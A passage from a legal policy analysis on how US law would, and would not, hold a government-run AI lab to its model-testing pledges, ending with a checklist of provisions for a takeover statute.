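The dismissals of 2025 weakened inspectors general further. In January, President Trump fired about 17 of them in one night without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors general who had sued because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. An inspector general at a government AI lab would know that a critical report could easily get them fired.

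The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is better protected. Only Congress can remove its head, the comptroller general, who serves a 15-year term. The president still nominates a new one when a term ends, as Gene Dodaro's did in December 2025. Congress also controls the GAO's budget. House Republicans proposed cutting it by almost half in 2025, but that did not become law.

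The GAO's independence from the president limits what it can do. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Congress therefore could not let the comptroller general, who heads the GAO, block the release of a model. The GAO could investigate the tests and publish its findings, but it may have trouble obtaining the records. It sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 for information about his energy task force, and a judge dismissed the case for lack of standing.

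### Limits that bind only the government

The Constitution would restrict a government lab in ways it does not restrict a private one. For example, an agency could not freely make its chatbot refuse to serve the president's critics, and it would have to follow the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches if it used the model to monitor Americans. A takeover could therefore give some legal force to a promise not to use AI for mass surveillance.

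The Constitution would do little to enforce a promise to test a model. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), Wisconsin social workers had received repeated reports that a father was beating his young son, but they left the boy with him. The father eventually beat the boy so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally does not require the government to protect people from private violence. If an intruder used the untested model to attack a hospital, patients could hardly argue that the Constitution had required the lab to test it.

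### When a court can hold an agency to its word

The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court order an agency to take an action it has unlawfully failed to take. The example lab's old pledge would probably not be enough for such an order, even if the agency had repeated it on its own website.

*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) shows why. The Bureau of Land Management had said in a land-use plan that it would monitor off-road vehicles in part of Utah. Conservation groups sued, arguing that it had not done so. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them, because a court can compel only a specific action that the law requires. The plan described what the bureau expected to do with the time and money available, and did not create a binding duty.

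A policy statement can still matter if officials abandon it without adequately explaining why. In 2020 the Supreme Court set aside the Trump administration's decision to end DACA, a policy that protected some young immigrants from deportation. An earlier administration had created DACA in a memo, but people had come to rely on it, and officials had not properly considered that reliance. Hospitals that relied on the lab's testing promise could make a similar argument. Even if they won, the agency could write a better explanation and release the model again.

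Outsiders can do much more to enforce a regulation. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the government wanted to deport Joseph Accardi to Italy. Its regulations required an immigration board to use its own judgement, but Accardi claimed that before the board decided, the attorney general had circulated a list of people he wanted deported, including Accardi. The Supreme Court held that the attorney general had to follow his own regulations while they were in force, and gave Accardi a chance to prove his claim.

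Under the *Accardi* rule, an AI agency that turned the testing pledge into a regulation could not ignore that regulation. The agency could repeal it, but would normally have to invite public comments and give good reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the auto safety agency had not adequately explained the repeal.

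These protections have three large gaps:

- An agency does not need to invite comments on rules about military functions, so a Pentagon lab could drop its testing rule much faster.
- Congress can exempt a body from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, as it did with the Postal Service.
- Whoever sues needs standing. A person who merely fears that the model might one day help an attacker will probably not have it.

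### How well governments follow safety rules

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) provides the best evidence on government compliance. It compares publicly and privately owned facilities that do the same work and must obey the same federal environmental laws. The study covers air pollution at about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and drinking water at nearly 4,300 utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. It adjusts for differences such as facility size, state, past violations, and local poverty and unemployment.

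Public facilities broke the rules more often:

| Measure | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Any failure to comply with the Clean Air Act | About 9% more likely |
| "High-priority" violation of the Clean Air Act | About 20% more likely |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more |

The last row is the closest match for the example lab. A water utility commits a monitoring violation when it does not take enough samples, test them properly or report the results. Konisky and Teodoro consider such violations a better indicator of management than health violations, which can result from a polluted river.

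Regulators also seemed more lenient towards public facilities. Public power plants and hospitals that violated the Clean Air Act were about 20% less likely to receive a fine. Water regulators were 3% less likely to take formal action against a public utility, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Konisky and Teodoro give a political explanation for these results. A public manager may need politicians to approve higher charges before fixing a problem, while a private firm can more easily pass the cost to customers. A regulator that fines a public body takes money from the public it is supposed to protect, and it cannot realistically threaten to close the US Navy. Public bodies can also ask politicians for an exemption. The Tennessee Valley Authority did so after the Supreme Court stopped its nearly finished Tellico Dam in 1978 to save the snail darter, a small fish. Congress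 exempted the dam the following year.

The study is only a rough guide to AI. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, and only 15 of the power plants, 49 of the hospitals and 73 of the water utilities were federal. A federal AI lab with a large budget would not have a small town's difficulty paying for tests. The differences were also small in absolute terms. Public ownership raised the chance of a Clean Air Act violation by about one percentage point, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included every type of large air polluter. Konisky himself warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

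However, the study probably understates the problem for AI in one respect. Congress had made these environmental laws apply to public facilities, so regulators could act when they wanted to, but no such law yet covers a federal AI lab.

### How Congress restored a lost lever

Congress has repaired this kind of gap before. Federal sites had long had a reputation as some of the worst violators of environmental law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Environmental Laws at Federal Facilities* (1990). One of them was the Energy Department's uranium plant in Fernald, Ohio. The state sued in 1986 over pollution and hazardous waste, and the two sides settled everything except whether Ohio could collect penalties for past violations, which they left to the courts. The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992) puts those penalties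 at $250,000.

In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled for the department. It distinguished coercive fines, which pressure a polluter to obey a court order, from punitive fines for past violations. The department accepted that it could face coercive fines, but the Court found no clear waiver of its immunity from punitive ones, partly because the penalty sections applied to a "person" and the general definitions of that word left out the United States. In the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, the Court admitted that without punitive fines an agency might break a law it would otherwise have obeyed. Under the same approach, a government AI lab could release its first untested model without paying a fine, and would risk one only if it then disobeyed a court order.

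Congress was already working on a bill, and it passed the *Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992* less than six months after the ruling. The act requires federal sites to pay fines under hazardous-waste law, regardless of whether the fines are "punitive or coercive in nature". It also adds every federal department and agency to the definition of "person", lets states inspect federal sites, and requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to act against those sites just as it would against anyone else. In an explanation published by the EPA, the negotiators confirmed that they chose the wording to cover both kinds of fine.

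The act contains several compromises. The Energy Department said it needed three years to develop treatments for waste that was both radioactive and hazardous, so Congress delayed fines for storing that waste. After the three years, the department could still avoid the fines by following an approved treatment plan. A federal agency can also meet the head of the EPA before an order against it becomes final. EPA notes attached to the White House's *Federal Facility Compliance Act* (1992) show that officials were still working out when to hold this meeting and who should attend.

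Individual officials do not have to pay civil fines, but they can face criminal charges. In 1989 a jury convicted three civilian engineers of hazardous-waste crimes. The engineers had developed chemical weapons for the Army in Maryland. A similar rule for AI could make it a crime for an official to certify a test that nobody had run.

The act also fixed only the waste law. *Department of Energy v. Ohio* concerned the Clean Water Act too, but Congress did not add the same waiver to that law. A takeover statute would similarly have to restore each enforcement lever separately.

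### The exemption for Groom Lake

The hazardous-waste law lets the president exempt a federal site if this is in the "paramount interest of the United States". Each exemption lasts at most one year, but the president can renew it (OpenJurist, *42 USC 6961*). The president must report the exemptions and the reasons for them to Congress every January.

In the 1990s, former workers at the secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, often called Area 51, sued, alleging that the base had burned toxic waste in open pits. President Bill Clinton exempted the base from any waste rule that would require it to disclose classified information to unauthorised people (Federal Register, 1995). The White House (1998) told Congress that he had done so again in September 1997, and President George W. Bush was still issuing the exemption in 2003, according to an order on GovInfo.

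The exemption kept secret the information that outsiders would have needed to prove that the Air Force had burned toxic waste, but it did not permit the burning. A president could do the same for an AI lab by leaving the testing rule in force but exempting the lab from publishing the results.

### A checklist for a takeover statute

Congress would need most of the following provisions if it moved the example lab into an agency or a government corporation. It would need few of them if the government took only a minority stake, because the lab would remain an ordinary company.

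1. Name the lab a "person". The statute should list each law that the word is meant to cover, including Section 5 of the FTC Act, for which the postal provision in 39 U.S.C. 409(d) is a ready model. This costs almost nothing to write, but it exposes the lab to rules written for businesses. The government could evade it by moving the models to another agency, so the definition should cover any federal body that trains or releases them.

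2. Waive immunity. The waiver should mention court orders, compensation and punitive fines separately, and it should rule out the discretionary-function exception for the promised tests. Taxpayers would bear the cost, which could be enormous after a serious cyberattack, so Congress would probably set a limit. The lab might also ignore the threat if the Treasury paid its bills. Since 2002, agencies have had to repay the Treasury for certain discrimination and whistleblower awards, and Congress could apply the same rule here.

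3. Consent to state law. It would not be enough to say that the lab must obey state AI laws, because New York and Illinois cover only nongovernmental organisations and all three states exclude lawful federal activity. Congress should say that the states may treat the lab as if it were a private developer. The price is that a state could delay a national project. States might also use fines to raise money, which is why the 1992 act generally makes them spend such fines on the environment. A later Congress could withdraw its consent in a few lines of a budget bill.

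4. Make the pledge a mandatory rule. For example, the statute could say that nobody may release a model until staff have completed the three named tests and the director has signed the results. This would remove the discretion that protects officials from injury claims (Step 4), and it would make a missing test a violation that staff could report. Precise rules go out of date, however, so the agency should be able to replace a test after public comment but not to waive it. Officials could still run a token test or avoid the word "release". The Pentagon had received more than 600 F-35 fighters for the US armed forces before it approved full production in 2024, although the law requires a major weapon to complete realistic testing first. It had bought them all under the label of "low-rate" production.

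5. Give outsiders standing. Congress cannot let people sue if they have suffered no injury, but it can create a right to information. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue because they could not get information that they believed a lobbying group had to publish by law. If the statute required the lab to publish a summary of every test, a customer who needed the missing summary to choose a model might have standing before anyone was hurt. This would bring more lawsuits, some of them from competitors that wanted to slow the lab down. The government could defeat many of them by classifying the summaries.

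6. Protect staff disclosures. The statute should place the lab under the Whistleblower Protection Act, forbid the president to exclude it, and let staff take a retaliation claim to a jury if the Merit Systems Protection Board is slow. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. She also proposes a channel that has to resolve a safety objection, with a representative to keep the objector anonymous. Managers would spend time on mistaken complaints, and a broader right to disclose could increase the risk of leaks. They could still get rid of a tester by revoking her security clearance, unless Congress also let a court review that decision.

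7. Fund an independent evaluator. Hastings-Woodhouse goes further and proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority to block the training of a new model. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the members of such a board. An evaluator that only reports to Congress is easier to protect but cannot stop a release. Either would need expensive specialists and computing. The Pentagon's office for independent weapons testing shows how a government can weaken an evaluator without abolishing it: in May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half.

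The statute could make the evaluator harder to bypass by forbidding the lab to spend any funds, including its own income, on releasing a model until the evaluator had sent its report to Congress. A president who dismissed the evaluator would then delay the release instead of speeding it up. The president could still appoint a more compliant evaluator, so the report should also go to the GAO, whose head the president cannot dismiss.

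Any president would probably insist on a national security exemption, and a bill without one might not pass. Judging by Groom Lake, each exemption should cover one model and expire after a few months, and Congress should have to approve any renewal. No exemption should let the lab hide whether it ran a test. For example, the lab could keep the results of a biological-weapons test secret, but it would have to say publicly if it never ran one.

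Congress would have the most influence over these terms before it approved the money or legal powers for a takeover. Afterwards, the president could veto a bill that made the lab easier to sue, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override the veto.
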